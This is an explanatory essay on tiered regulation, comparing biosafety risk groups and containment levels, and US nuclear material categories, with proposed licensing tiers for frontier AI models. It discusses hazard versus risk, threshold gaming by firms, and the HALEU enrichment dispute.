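# Biosafety Levels and Nuclear Material Categories as Models for Tiered AI Regulation

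## Hazards, tiers and licences: the ideas needed

Tiered regulation sorts dangerous things, or the people and firms that handle them, into a few ordered classes and places heavier duties on the higher ones. Biology and nuclear energy have long-standing examples. Laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels, each with its own practices, equipment and building features. Nuclear regulators divide plutonium and certain forms of uranium into categories by type, quantity and enrichment. In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, borrowed this pattern for its own policy of AI Safety Levels. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discussed government licences for the most capable AI models. Such licences would need some way to decide how much to require of each model, and the biological and nuclear schemes are natural places to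 look for one. Whether they would suit AI depends on how they work in detail, which rests on a few general ideas.

### Hazard and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm, whatever precautions people take around it. Risk is how likely that harm is, and how severe, given how people handle the hazard. Ireland's workplace safety regulator explains the difference with a puddle. In the Health and Safety Authority's *Hazard and Risk*, water on the floor of a room is a slipping hazard to anyone who walks through. Put a barrier across the way in and the water is as slippery as before, but hardly anyone will slip on it. The hazard remains and the risk has nearly gone. (Mopping the floor would remove both.)

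The Authority's formal definition of risk mentions only likelihood, but the Authority also considers severity when it ranks risks. It always rates exposure to airborne asbestos as high, because a single exposure may cause fatal lung disease, and it suggests a very low rating for brief work at a display screen. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of likelihood and severity. This definition is more useful for rules about rare disasters, because likelihood alone would make almost everything look safe.

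Regulators who sort by hazard and those who sort by risk can classify the same thing differently. If a puddle has a barrier around it, a regulator who sorts by hazard leaves it in the same class, while one who sorts by risk moves it down. Sorting by risk can also become circular. If precautions lower the tier, and the tier determines which precautions the law demands, then taking the precautions removes the duty to take them. Biosafety practice avoids this by classifying microbes separately from laboratory precautions.

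### Four questions for any tiered regime

Every tiered regime has to answer four questions, whatever it regulates:

1. What does it classify? It could be a substance, a quantity, an activity, a building or a firm.
2. What is the trigger, the measurable fact that places a thing in a tier?
3. What does each tier require?
4. Who decides when the answer is unclear?

French labour law classifies firms, and its best-known threshold is a workforce of 50. A firm that reaches it must create a works council and a health and safety committee and report detailed information on its employees to the Labour Ministry, among other duties listed in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016).

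Even a threshold of 50 employees can leave room for doubt. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) describes how employees were counted in the years up to 2015. Full-time permanent staff counted in full, part-time staff in proportion to their hours, fixed-term staff in proportion to the time they had been present over the previous twelve months, and most apprentices not at all. In 2015 a firm had to have a works council only if it had reached 50 in at least twelve months of the previous three years. An exact calculation required full details of every contract, which neither individual workers nor outside unions could obtain. The employer did the count and did not have to declare the result, so in practice the regulated party decided the unclear cases.

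### Licences, funding conditions and guidance

Two regimes with identical tiers can still differ in what happens to someone who ignores them.

A licence is the strictest arrangement because the activity is unlawful until an agency permits it. US law requires one for special nuclear material, which means plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium enriched in uranium-233 or uranium-235. Under the federal regulations (eCFR), nobody they cover may own, acquire, possess, use or transfer this material except as a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) authorises. The Commission may not issue a licence that it finds would be "inimical to the common defense and security" or an unreasonable risk to public health and safety. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commission proposed amendments to this and other parts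 of the regulations that would speed up the construction of nuclear fuel facilities.

A condition of funding applies only to organisations that accept the money. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of biomedical research, attaches to its grants a set of safety guidelines for work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids (roughly, DNA and RNA that scientists have spliced together or made artificially). According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, an organisation that receives NIH support for such research must apply the guidelines to all its projects of that kind, including those that NIH does not fund, and must maintain a biosafety committee to review the experiments. If it fails to comply, NIH can suspend or end the award, or require prior approval for projects. A private company that takes no NIH money for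 this work is not subject to the condition, though separate regulations on the most dangerous pathogens may still apply to it.

Guidance is advice from an agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* contrasts it with legislative rules, which agencies make under authority from Congress and which have legal effect. Guidance generally binds neither the agency nor the public, although lawyers disagree about documents that interpret existing rules. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommends that they state prominently that guidance is not binding, and that they avoid words like "shall" and "must" unless a statute or regulation requires the act in question. The standard US manual on biosafety levels, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical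 Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, is guidance. Its foreword calls it an advisory document and says it was not intended as a regulatory one, "although we recognize that some may use it in that way." Advice like this gains force when a funder or regulator requires people to follow it.

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels have a weaker footing than any of these, because the company wrote them into its own policy and can change them.

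### Why regulators use tiers, and what tiers cost

Nuclear specialists call this principle the graded approach. *Use of a Graded Approach in the Application of the Management System* (2014), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body for nuclear safety and safeguards, describes it as a method of matching the strictness of control to the risk from losing it. The IAEA's 2022 glossary, as quoted by the Finnish research institute VTT, adds the qualification "to the extent practicable". A uniform rule cannot do this, because one strict enough for the deadliest viruses would shut down teaching laboratories that grow yeast, and one suited to yeast would leave the people who study those viruses almost unprotected.

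Economists have another argument for tiers, based on the cost of compliance, much of which is fixed. A $100,000 audit takes 10% of the revenue of a firm that earns $1 million, but only 0.01% of the revenue of a firm that earns $1 billion. Bradford's *Does Size Matter?* uses such economies of scale to examine when exemptions for small businesses make sense. Douglas and Land Pejoska conclude in *Regulation and small business*, an article for the Australian Treasury, that tiering can raise a regulation's net benefit to society. In *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, Brock and Evans (1985) use "tiering" to mean lighter requirements for smaller firms.

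The economic argument, unlike the safety argument, depends on Bradford's assumption that the benefits of regulating a firm generally grow with its size. That is plausible for pollution or employment practices, but it fails where a small firm can do enormous damage. For example, nobody would propose lighter rules for a small business that held enough plutonium for one nuclear bomb. Tiers based on a firm's size may therefore conflict with tiers based on the danger of what it holds, and AI regulators have to choose between them.

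Whatever they follow, tiers create boundaries, and at a boundary the duties jump. Garicano and colleagues work out what a rational manager does about it. In their model a manager of ability α who employs *n* workers produces α*f*(*n*), where each extra worker adds a little less than the one before. With a wage of *w*, and no more than 49 workers, the profit is

α*f*(*n*) − *wn*.

From the fiftieth worker on, the labour rules act like a tax. Each worker costs τ*w*, with τ slightly above 1, and the firm also pays a fixed cost *F*, so the profit becomes

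α*f*(*n*) − τ*wn* − *F*.

A manager whose ideal firm would have 55 workers stops at 49 to avoid the rules that apply from 50. Only a manager able enough to run a distinctly larger firm finds it worth crossing that line. In the paper's numerical example, the rules add one per cent to the cost of each worker, plus a fixed charge of seven per cent of one worker's wage. Even this light burden leaves no firms with between 50 and 59 workers.

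French tax records for 1995 to 2007 showed a blurred version of this pattern, with a bulge of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. Garicano and colleagues estimated from this distortion that the rules cost as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. They put the welfare loss at 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely.

Employers themselves declared the headcounts in the tax returns. When Askenazy and colleagues instead worked out each firm's size from social security files, which list employees one by one, the peak at 49 disappeared. Many firms had grown past 50 employees and gone on declaring fewer. They ran little risk, because in practice there was no penalty for a false declaration, and whether a firm had a works council or a profit-sharing scheme turned out to depend on the size it declared. The social security files are better evidence of what firms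 did, since an employer can hardly hide people for whom it pays contributions. The 3.4 per cent figure is therefore probably too high, though it is not known by how much.

So a firm near a boundary can limit its growth, or it can grow and report a smaller number. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, imposed stricter standards on US banks once their assets reached $50 billion, a threshold that Congress later moved to $100 billion and $250 billion. In a paper critical of such thresholds, the International Center for Law & Economics (2026) describes banks that slow their growth or rearrange their balance sheets as they approach a threshold, and others that merge to spread compliance costs over a larger business. It also complains that Congress and regulators often failed to explain why they chose a particular number. Adding tiers would make each jump in requirements smaller,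 but regulators would have to justify more thresholds.

### Terms from AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in about this sense. Anderljung and colleagues had earlier defined frontier models as highly capable general models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. They chose "could" because many precautions have to start before anyone knows whether a model has such abilities, and they concede that their wording is too imprecise for a statute. The first definition is more common, but it is hard to build tiers on because the frontier moves. Koessler and colleagues named GPT-4 as an example in 2024, and newer models are now far more capable, but GPT-4 can still help someone do any harm it could help them do then.

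Model weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that a developer adjusts during training to determine how the model responds to an input. They are stored in files, and anyone who obtains a copy can run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor it, and can often train it to stop refusing requests.

Capability evaluations test what a model can do, and the ones that matter for licensing check for dangerous abilities, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Passing such a test shows that a model has the ability, but a model may fail either because it lacks the ability or because the testers didn't find a way to bring it out. Anderljung and colleagues stress that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and that new techniques can enhance a model after its release, so they want developers to repeat the assessment when significant new information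 turns up.

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, beyond what other available help would give them. If ten in a hundred people would succeed with textbooks and a search engine, and fifteen in a hundred would succeed if they also had the model, the uplift is five percentage points. A model that recites dangerous facts available in any library may provide almost no uplift.

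Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, theft or harmful behaviour of a model. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and they monitor users for abuse and protect the weights from theft. A dangerous capability is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm, and most safeguards are barriers around it.

Regulators could use several measures to trigger heavier duties. Training computation is easy to measure, and developers can forecast it before training starts, but Koessler and colleagues call it a very imperfect proxy for risk. The EU's AI Act still treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as posing systemic risk and places stricter requirements on their providers. Koessler and colleagues think capabilities are a better proxy and would have companies rely mainly on those. They argue that an estimate of the risk itself would be the ideal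 trigger in theory, but that such estimates are still highly unreliable, and that a limit on estimated risk may tempt developers to produce artificially low ones.

### The choice a licence would pose

Anderljung and colleagues present licensing as one option among several. A government could license the deployment of frontier models, and potentially their development, or it could write safety standards and empower a supervisory authority to punish breaches. They worry that regulation could stifle innovation or move too slowly to keep up with the technology.

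A government that opted for licences could place the same duties on every holder, such as running the same tests and guarding model weights equally well. The authority would then have to police only the boundary that decides who needs a licence. But the duties would have to suit both a model that barely counts as frontier and one that gives real help to a weapon-maker. Tiered duties would fit each model more closely, though they would give developers a reason to keep their models just below the next threshold. The safety standards that Anderljung and colleagues propose lean towards grading. Each model's assessed risk would determine whether it could be released without restriction, released with safeguards, or not deployed at all.

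## Risk groups and biosafety levels

Biologists use two scales that run from 1 to 4, and people often confuse them. A risk group (RG1 to RG4) classifies a microbe by the disease it causes in people and the treatments available. A biosafety level (BSL-1 to BSL-4) describes the laboratory conditions chosen for a particular piece of work. A microbe's risk group does not by itself determine the biosafety level, because the choice also depends on a risk assessment. Under French labour law, by contrast, a firm's headcount directly determines its duties.

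### What puts a microbe in a risk group

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which contains a draft policy to replace the agency's current guidelines, lists the factors used to assign microbes to risk groups. Some concern the microbe: how ill it makes people, how many of them die, how it is transmitted, how small a dose can cause infection, how readily it spreads and how long it survives in the environment. Others concern the population, including its existing immunity, the availability of vaccines and treatments, and the burden on hospitals.

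NIH's present guidelines boil these down to four definitions:

- RG1 microbes do not cause disease in healthy adults. The weakened strains of *E. coli* that laboratories use to copy DNA belong here.
- RG2 microbes cause disease that is rarely serious, and doctors can often prevent or treat it. St. Olaf College's *Risk Groups*, a guide for the college's own staff, lists the bacterium *Chlamydia* as an example.
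- RG3 microbes cause serious or lethal disease, for which prevention or treatment may exist. The tuberculosis bacterium is the most familiar one.
- RG4 microbes are likely to cause serious or lethal disease, and there is usually no prevention or treatment. Ebola virus is the standard case. (St. Olaf's advice to its staff on RG4 begins "Don't Do It!")

A microbe's risk group depends partly on the available treatments, so the group can in principle change while the microbe stays the same. In practice it changes slowly. Doctors have had a vaccine and two antibody treatments for the best-known species of Ebola virus since about 2020, and the virus is still in RG4.

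The definitions also assume a healthy adult. NIH notes that pregnancy, weakened immunity or some prescribed medicines can make a person more susceptible, so an RG2 agent may be more dangerous to a technician with a suppressed immune system than its label suggests.

A microbe's risk group measures something closer to hazard than risk, because it does not depend on how anyone handles the microbe. The World Health Organization (WHO)'s *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) gives the example of a vial of blood that contains Ebola virus, which poses no risk to the laboratory's staff until they come into contact with the blood.

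### What each biosafety level adds

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH describe the biosafety levels in their joint manual, the US standard. Its sixth edition appeared in 2020, and ABSA International, the professional association for biosafety staff, condensed it in *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021). The levels are cumulative, so each row of this table includes everything in the rows above it. The left-hand column lists a microbe that scientists typically grow at each level.

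| Level | Practices | Equipment | Building |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BSL-1 (laboratory *E. coli*) | Hand-washing, no eating or drinking, careful use of needles, disinfection of work surfaces, a safety manual | Gloves and other basic protective clothing | An ordinary laboratory with a sink and adequate lighting |
| BSL-2 (*Chlamydia*) | Limited access, an occupational health programme | A biosafety cabinet for any step that may splash or create an aerosol | Self-closing doors, an eyewash station |
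| BSL-3 (tuberculosis bacterium) | Controlled access, two layers of container for live material that leaves the room | A biosafety cabinet for all work with live material, solid-front gowns, respirators if needed | Two self-closing doors in a row, a hands-free sink, ducted ventilation that draws air inwards |
| BSL-4 (Ebola virus) | Change of clothes on the way in, shower on the way out, daily checks of containment and life support, decontamination of all waste | Full-body suits with their own air supply | Airlocks, a sealed inner shell, separate ventilation that does not recirculate air, an autoclave that opens on both sides of the wall |

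An aerosol is a cloud of particles small enough to inhale. Ordinary laboratory work routinely produces aerosols, for instance when someone shakes a tube or empties a pipette too quickly. A biosafety cabinet is a ventilated workspace that uses directed airflow to keep aerosols away from the worker and passes the exhaust through a fine filter. An autoclave sterilises equipment and waste with pressurised steam.

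The top two levels rely heavily on air pressure. A BSL-3 laboratory has lower pressure than the corridor outside, so air flows in when a door opens and the microbes stay inside. A BSL-4 suit has higher pressure than the room, so if it tears, air flows out and away from the wearer.

The biggest practical step is from BSL-2 to BSL-3. A laboratory can reach BSL-2 largely by buying a biosafety cabinet and training its staff. BSL-3 is meant for agents that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled, and it requires doors and ventilation that are expensive to add to a finished building.

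Laboratories also work between the levels, so a single number only roughly describes their safety measures. ABSA International notes that the manual may recommend a BSL-2 room with BSL-3 practices for strains of *Chlamydia psittaci* that do not come from birds. NIH's draft requires "BSL-3 enhanced", or BSL-3 with extra precautions, for work with the 1918 pandemic influenza virus.

### How an assessment arrives at a level

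CDC describes the manual's core principle as "protocol-driven risk assessment" and concedes that no single document could cover every combination of risks and precautions. The sixth edition breaks the assessment into six steps. They appear in this order in Stony Brook University's *Biosafety Risk Assessment / Risk Groups*:

1. Identify the hazardous characteristics of the microbe, including its risk group.
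2. Identify the hazards of the procedures, such as aerosols, needles, large volumes or work with infected animals.
3. Choose a biosafety level and any additional precautions.
4. Review the choice with a biosafety professional, an expert on the subject and the institution's biosafety committee.
5. Check that the staff are proficient and that the safety equipment works.
6. Revisit the precautions regularly and change them if necessary.

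A risk assessment starts with the agent's risk group, then considers the planned laboratory procedures, and then assigns a biosafety level, so the risk group alone does not determine the level. Two scientists working with the same virus can need different biosafety levels because one dilutes a sample and the other exposes mice to it as an aerosol.

Hantaviruses live in rodents, and some cause a severe lung disease in people who breathe in dust from the animals' droppings. NIH places them in RG3. If the risk group alone determined the biosafety level, all work with them, including routine blood tests on patients who might be infected, would require a BSL-3 laboratory, which few hospitals have.

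In the manual's 2009 edition, CDC and NIH recommended more graduated precautions. Technicians could test blood serum from possibly infected patients at BSL-2, using a biosafety cabinet for any step that might splash or create an aerosol. For tissue samples, the agencies recommended BSL-3 practices in a BSL-2 room, and for growing the virus in cells and purifying it, a full BSL-3 laboratory. All three tasks involve the same virus, but they differ in how much of it is present and how it could reach the worker. Serum contains only the virus already in the patient's blood, and nobody knew whether that was enough to infect anyone. Culturing makes more of the virus, and purification concentrates it.

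The sixth edition treats *Burkholderia pseudomallei*, the bacterium that causes melioidosis, in a similar way. According to ABSA International, CDC and NIH now recommend BSL-3 for most handling of contaminated samples, and BSL-2 when a clinical laboratory starts a culture from a patient's specimen.

Scientists who assess their own work have an interest in choosing a low level, since a higher one costs money and slows them down. The main check is step 4. NIH's draft policy requires the lead scientist to make an initial assessment and the institution's committee to make an independent one. The committee must have at least five members, two of them from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. The draft also sets some minimum levels. Work on organisms with gene drives, which are genetic elements that spread through a population faster than normal inheritance allows, must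 take place at BSL-2 or above. For a laboratory-made influenza virus, the draft does base the level directly on risk group, using the group of the virus that supplied most of the genome segments.

At a 2016 US National Academies workshop on revising the manual, Patricia Delarosa of NIH said that it was good at telling users when to raise the level for a special procedure but offered very little on when they could lower it. Risk assessments are supposed to reflect current evidence, but cautious institutions often wait for the next edition. The workshop's chair, Bob Ellis of Colorado State University, passed on a complaint that some institutions ignore new evidence about an agent until the manual includes it. The sixth edition came out eleven years after the fifth.

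### Where the two scales came from

By the early 1970s, the CDC had sorted disease agents into four classes in a booklet called *Classification of Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard*. But American laboratories still had no detailed common code for working with these agents.

The argument over recombinant DNA led to a tiered system of containment. Biologists had learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, and Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected and he held off. In 1974 Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers to postpone certain experiments. At a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed that most of the work could resume if containment matched the estimated risk. NIH turned this into guidelines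 in 1976, with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and further requirements for weakened host bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory.

NIH based its rules for spliced DNA on where the DNA came from, because nobody had ever fallen ill from spliced DNA. DNA from primates needed stricter containment than DNA from cold-blooded animals because it was thought more likely to carry viruses that infect people. NIH began to relax the rules in 1978, after several years of work had produced no sign of the feared harm.

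CDC and NIH published the first edition of their manual in 1984 and applied four levels to work with ordinary pathogens as well. Laboratories now had four classes of microbe and four levels of containment with matching numbers, and many people stopped distinguishing them. At the 2016 workshop, Ellis relayed a complaint that users wrongly treated "risk group" and "biosafety level" as interchangeable. According to the workshop's summary, Ellis himself had said earlier in the discussion that if research shows an agent is safe to handle at BSL-2 instead of BSL-3, its risk group drops from 3 to 2.

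Ten years later, some people still treated risk groups and biosafety levels as interchangeable. ABSA International (2026) attached anonymous comments from biosafety professionals to a letter to NIH. One wrote, "I'm so old Risk Groups DO NOT equal Biosafety Level and now they're interchangeable". The same person recalled that NIH used to put more viruses in RG3 because scientists understood them less. By that account, some of the old classifications reflected limited knowledge as much as danger. Anthropic similarly combined risk classification and containment in the first version of its policy, where an AI Safety Level was both a class of models and a set of safeguards.

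### Why WHO stopped matching groups to levels

WHO helped spread the confusion between risk groups and biosafety levels. Its manual, first published in 1983, described both scales for an international readership. The 2004 edition defined a biosafety level as the combination of facilities and procedures required for working with agents from various risk groups, which a reader could easily take to mean one level per group.

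In the foreword to the fourth edition, WHO acknowledges that its earlier approach led to the misconception that an agent's risk group "directly corresponds" to a laboratory's biosafety level. This view leaves out the procedure and staff competence. WHO also cites a review of recent laboratory infections, which were mostly caused by human factors rather than engineering failures. Staff had gone without protective equipment or used it badly, skipped the risk assessment, or injured themselves with needles.

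That review is good evidence that training matters, but weaker evidence that buildings matter less than people had thought, because infections occur in laboratories that already have cabinets and ventilation. If the engineering works well, human error will cause most of the remaining accidents.

WHO also had practical reasons. When it released the new edition, it pointed out that diagnostic laboratories now mostly use molecular methods such as the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies genetic material until there is enough to detect, instead of growing the microbe, which is much riskier. A rule that sends every sample of a dangerous virus to a high-level laboratory makes less sense when most tests no longer involve growing it. Such a rule also puts the greatest financial burden on poorer countries, and WHO wants them to be able to run their own tests.

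The fourth edition of the WHO manual still has three tiers: core requirements for all laboratories, heightened control measures for work whose risk the core requirements cannot reduce to an acceptable level, and maximum containment measures for work where an escape could be catastrophic. The tier now depends on the assessed risk of the activity, and the microbe is only one factor in that risk. Laboratories choose among the heightened measures based on that assessment, whereas BSL-3 was a fixed package.

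The drawback of this flexibility is that the precautions depend entirely on the risk assessment. WHO defines acceptable risk as the risk that allows work to proceed "bearing in mind the expected benefit". It asks laboratories to consider their resources when they choose controls, and to consider whether the work should go ahead at all if they cannot control an unacceptable risk. An experienced and honest laboratory should choose more suitable precautions this way than by following a table, but an inspector can check a ventilation duct much more easily than a judgement about acceptable risk.

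The United States has only partly followed WHO. The sixth edition of the CDC and NIH manual, published the same year, puts more weight on risk assessment but keeps the four levels.

### What a laboratory must obey

The American manual is guidance partly because its publishers, CDC and NIH, have no regulatory authority, as Deborah Wilson of NIH, one of its editors, told the 2016 workshop. Some participants wanted firmer language. Jim Welch, of a foundation that promotes laboratory safety, objected to the word "should" in a passage on occupational health because some readers take it as permission to do nothing. Others wanted to keep recommendations that institutions could adapt. Paul Meechan of CDC observed that many institutions already turn the manual's general advice into more specific rules. States do something similar. New York's safety standards for clinical laboratories, for example,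 are consistent with the manual, according to training material from the Wadsworth Center, the state's public health laboratory.

The NIH guidelines bind only as a condition of funding, and only for work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, so an institution can grow an unmodified pathogen without having to follow them. According to NIH's comparison of the two texts (2026), the draft policy would also cover unmodified microbes that cause human disease, toxins, and the misfolded proteins called prions, but would no longer cover genetically modified plants. It would still bind only as a condition of funding.

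The select agent regulations are legally binding on anyone who possesses, uses or transfers listed microbes and toxins that threaten public health, agriculture or both, regardless of who funds the work. Ebola virus is on the list. Because the list determines what is covered, a laboratory cannot exempt itself through its own risk assessment.

These texts leave some laboratories with few obligations. The tuberculosis bacterium can kill, and scientists normally grow it at BSL-3, but it is not a select agent. If a private company takes no NIH money and grows an unmodified strain, there may be no federal rule that sets its biosafety level, although general workplace safety law still applies. NIH can only encourage such companies to comply voluntarily, and it has requested comment on how it might do so. ABSA International wants a single framework for biological risk assessment that operates "regardless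 of funding source", which would probably need legislation.

### Are risk groups still useful?

In August 2026, NIH asked whether risk groups still work as a baseline for risk assessment or whether the biosafety levels in the manual would work better. It asked specifically about genetically modified agents and is accepting comments until 19 October 2026.

Risk groups are assigned to natural microbes, so genetically modified ones are harder to classify. Deleting the genes a virus needs to replicate may make it far safer than its parent, while another change might let it infect new kinds of tissue or spread more easily. The parent's risk group becomes a less reliable guide as a laboratory makes more changes. Under the draft, scientists would start from the parent organism's risks and adjust for the effects of the modification. Agents too new to have a risk group or a recommended biosafety level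 would go to NIH for a decision.

In March, five months before NIH put the question in this form, ABSA International asked the agency to keep the current risk groups because people around the world understand them and use them as one element of a risk assessment. Its argument does not depend on the groups capturing the whole risk. A shared label lets a committee in Maryland and a laboratory in Singapore know roughly what they are discussing before either has seen the protocol.

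The comments attached to the letter were less uniform. One respondent wanted risk groups as "one input and not the backbone". Another found them too focused on humans and wanted a classification that also covered animals and the environment. A third wanted to reduce local judgement with a standard online tool that would take an agent's properties, such as its mutation rate and its potential to form aerosols, and return a mandatory minimum biosafety level, which would end the "negotiation" between scientists and management. That would bring back the automatic match that WHO abandoned, though with better inputs than a single group number. These are individual opinions from a survey, and the letter does not indicate how widely the profession shares them.

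A stronger reason to keep the groups is that, in NIH's own draft, they determine who reviews a project. One or a few members of the biosafety committee could approve work with an unmodified RG2 microbe on the committee's behalf, while work with unmodified RG3 and RG4 microbes would go to the full committee. A first request to handle an RG3 or RG4 agent at a lower biosafety level than usual would also need NIH's approval, but the committee could approve such a request for RG2 by itself. Committees currently need NIH's approval to lower containment for any project.

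Sorting projects by biosafety level instead would be circular, because a scientist who proposed a lower level would also get a lighter review. The draft already allows this for work with transgenic organisms at BSL-1, the lowest level, which qualifies for the quicker route, although the reviewers can still send it to the full committee.

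## Nuclear material categories and other limits based on quantity

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sorts special nuclear material into three categories by type, weight and, for uranium, enrichment, which is the share of uranium-235. This isotope, or variant of the element, sustains a chain reaction most easily. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The category depends mostly on measurement, whereas choosing a biosafety level requires discussion among people who know the microbe and the procedure. Category I gets the strictest protection, unlike in biosafety, where Level 1 is the least strict.

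### The three categories

The definitions in this table come from the NRC's *Safeguard Categories of SNM*. The weights include only the plutonium, uranium-233 or uranium-235, so 25 kg of uranium at 20% enrichment counts as 5 kg.

| Material | Category I (strategic) | Category II (moderate strategic significance) | Category III (low strategic significance) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium | 2,000 g or more | More than 500 g, less than 2,000 g | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
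| Uranium-233 | 2,000 g or more | More than 500 g, less than 2,000 g | More than 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235, in uranium enriched to 20% or more | 5,000 g or more | More than 1,000 g, less than 5,000 g | More than 15 g, up to 1,000 g |
| Uranium-235, in uranium enriched to 10% or more but less than 20% | No quantity | 10,000 g or more | More than 1,000 g, less than 10,000 g |
| Uranium-235, in uranium enriched above the natural level but less than 10% | No quantity | No quantity | 10,000 g or more |

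Under the Code of Federal Regulations, general reporting and record-keeping requirements begin at one gram, so they also apply to amounts too small for Category III.

Many sites hold more than one of these materials, so each category also has a formula for combinations. For Category I it is

grams = uranium-235 + 2.5 × (uranium-233 + plutonium),

and the line is at 5,000. The NRC calls this amount a formula quantity. Only uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more goes into the sum. For Category II the multiplier falls from 2.5 to 2 and the total must exceed 1,000 while staying short of a formula quantity. For Category III the grams simply add up, and the line is at 15.

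Each multiplier sets how many grams of uranium-235 a gram of plutonium counts as. Category I starts at 5,000 g of uranium-235 or 2,000 g of plutonium, so the multiplier is 2.5. The Category II limits are 1,000 g and 500 g, so the multiplier is 2. In Category III both limits are 15 g, so the multiplier is 1. Without the formula, a company could hold 4,999 g of uranium-235 and 1,999 g of plutonium, almost two formula quantities, and stay out of Category I.

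Suppose a site has 3,000 g of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 800 g of plutonium. Each would be in Category II by itself. Together they come to

3,000 + 2.5 × 800 = 5,000,

which is exactly a formula quantity, so the site is in Category I. Take away one gram of plutonium and the total is 3,000 + 2.5 × 799 = 4,997.5, which is Category II.

The category boundary is exact to the gram, but nobody measures a working plant's stock that precisely. Material sticks to pipes and ends up in scrap, and every measurement has an error. The regulations define the inventory difference as the quantity in the books minus the quantity found in a physical count, and they define a standard error for it. A company near the boundary does not have to determine its category by weighing its stock, because its NRC licence states in advance how much material it may possess, and the category follows from that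 limit. A company that wants to stay in Category II asks for less than 5,000 g and keeps a margin.

### Why radioactivity does not count

According to the NRC's *Categories of special nuclear material*, the grouping reflects potential for use in nuclear weapons. Ranking materials by radioactivity would give a very different order. Uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years, and workers can handle fresh uranium fuel with little more than gloves. Five kilograms of the pure isotope undergo about 400 million decays a second. The cobalt-60 in a typical cancer treatment machine undergoes about 150 trillion and can kill a person who stands near it unshielded. Yet cobalt-60 cannot sustain a chain reaction, so it is not special nuclear material and different rules cover it.

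Some of the arithmetic is still a crude measure of a material's usefulness for a weapon. The NRC's definitions treat all plutonium isotopes alike, including plutonium-238, which powers space probes and is a poor material for bombs because it gives off so much heat. The IAEA's recommendations on physical protection exclude plutonium that is more than 80% plutonium-238. The NRC's simpler rule errs on the side of caution for this isotope, but critics say its rules are too lenient for uranium enriched to just below 20%.

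### The jump at 20%

Under the NRC's definitions, 5 kg of uranium-235 is in Category I if the uranium is enriched to 20%, but in Category III if it is enriched to 19.75%, because Category II starts at 10 kg for enrichments of at least 10% but below 20%. No quantity of uranium enriched to 19.75% reaches Category I, so a site with 10 tonnes of uranium-235 at that enrichment is in Category II, the same as a site with 10 kg.

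The physics has no such step. Uranium becomes gradually more useful for a weapon as enrichment rises, since a smaller mass will do. The regulations themselves contain a smoother measure, the effective kilogram, which belongs to safeguards accounting and does not set the categories. For uranium at 1% enrichment or more, it is the weight of the uranium in kilograms multiplied by the square of its enrichment. Five kilograms of uranium-235 at 20% make up 25 kg of uranium, and

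25 × 0.20² = 1.00 effective kilogram.

Five kilograms of uranium contains 0.99 kg of uranium-235 at 19.75% enrichment, 1 kg at 20%, and 4.5 kg at 90%. The category boundary at 20% therefore puts amounts that differ by about 1% in two tiers, while a fourfold difference above 20% doesn't change the category.

Every numerical threshold does this to some extent, including the EU's threshold for the computation used to train AI models. The smooth measure shows where the tiers distort most, and a regulator could check any proposed boundary against it. It does not remove the problem, because a regulator assigning fixed sets of duties must still decide at how many effective kilograms each set begins.

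Extra uranium-235 makes almost every reactor design easier, but uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as highly enriched, which brings political trouble and Category I security. Most designers of the new reactors therefore favour 19.75%, much as French employers responded to a threshold of 50 workers by staying just below it. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) note this preference in *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium*, a policy article in *Science* that started a long argument about the 20% line.

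### The dispute over HALEU

The NRC's *Physical Security Requirements for Facilities With Category II Quantities* defines high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) as uranium enriched to between 5% and 20%. Kemp and colleagues use the term only for enrichment of 10% or more, the level at which Category II becomes possible. Most commercial reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5%, but many of the smaller reactors that companies want to build need higher enrichment. To support them, the US Department of Energy offered up to $4 billion in 2020 towards two demonstration reactors that would use tonnes of HALEU, and Congress later added $2.72 billion for private production of low-enriched fuel, including HALEU.

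Kemp and colleagues argued that the practical enrichment limit for weapons is below 20%, so a single reactor might contain enough HALEU for a bomb. One of them, Richard Garwin, had helped to design the first hydrogen bomb, and another, Edwin Lyman, directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

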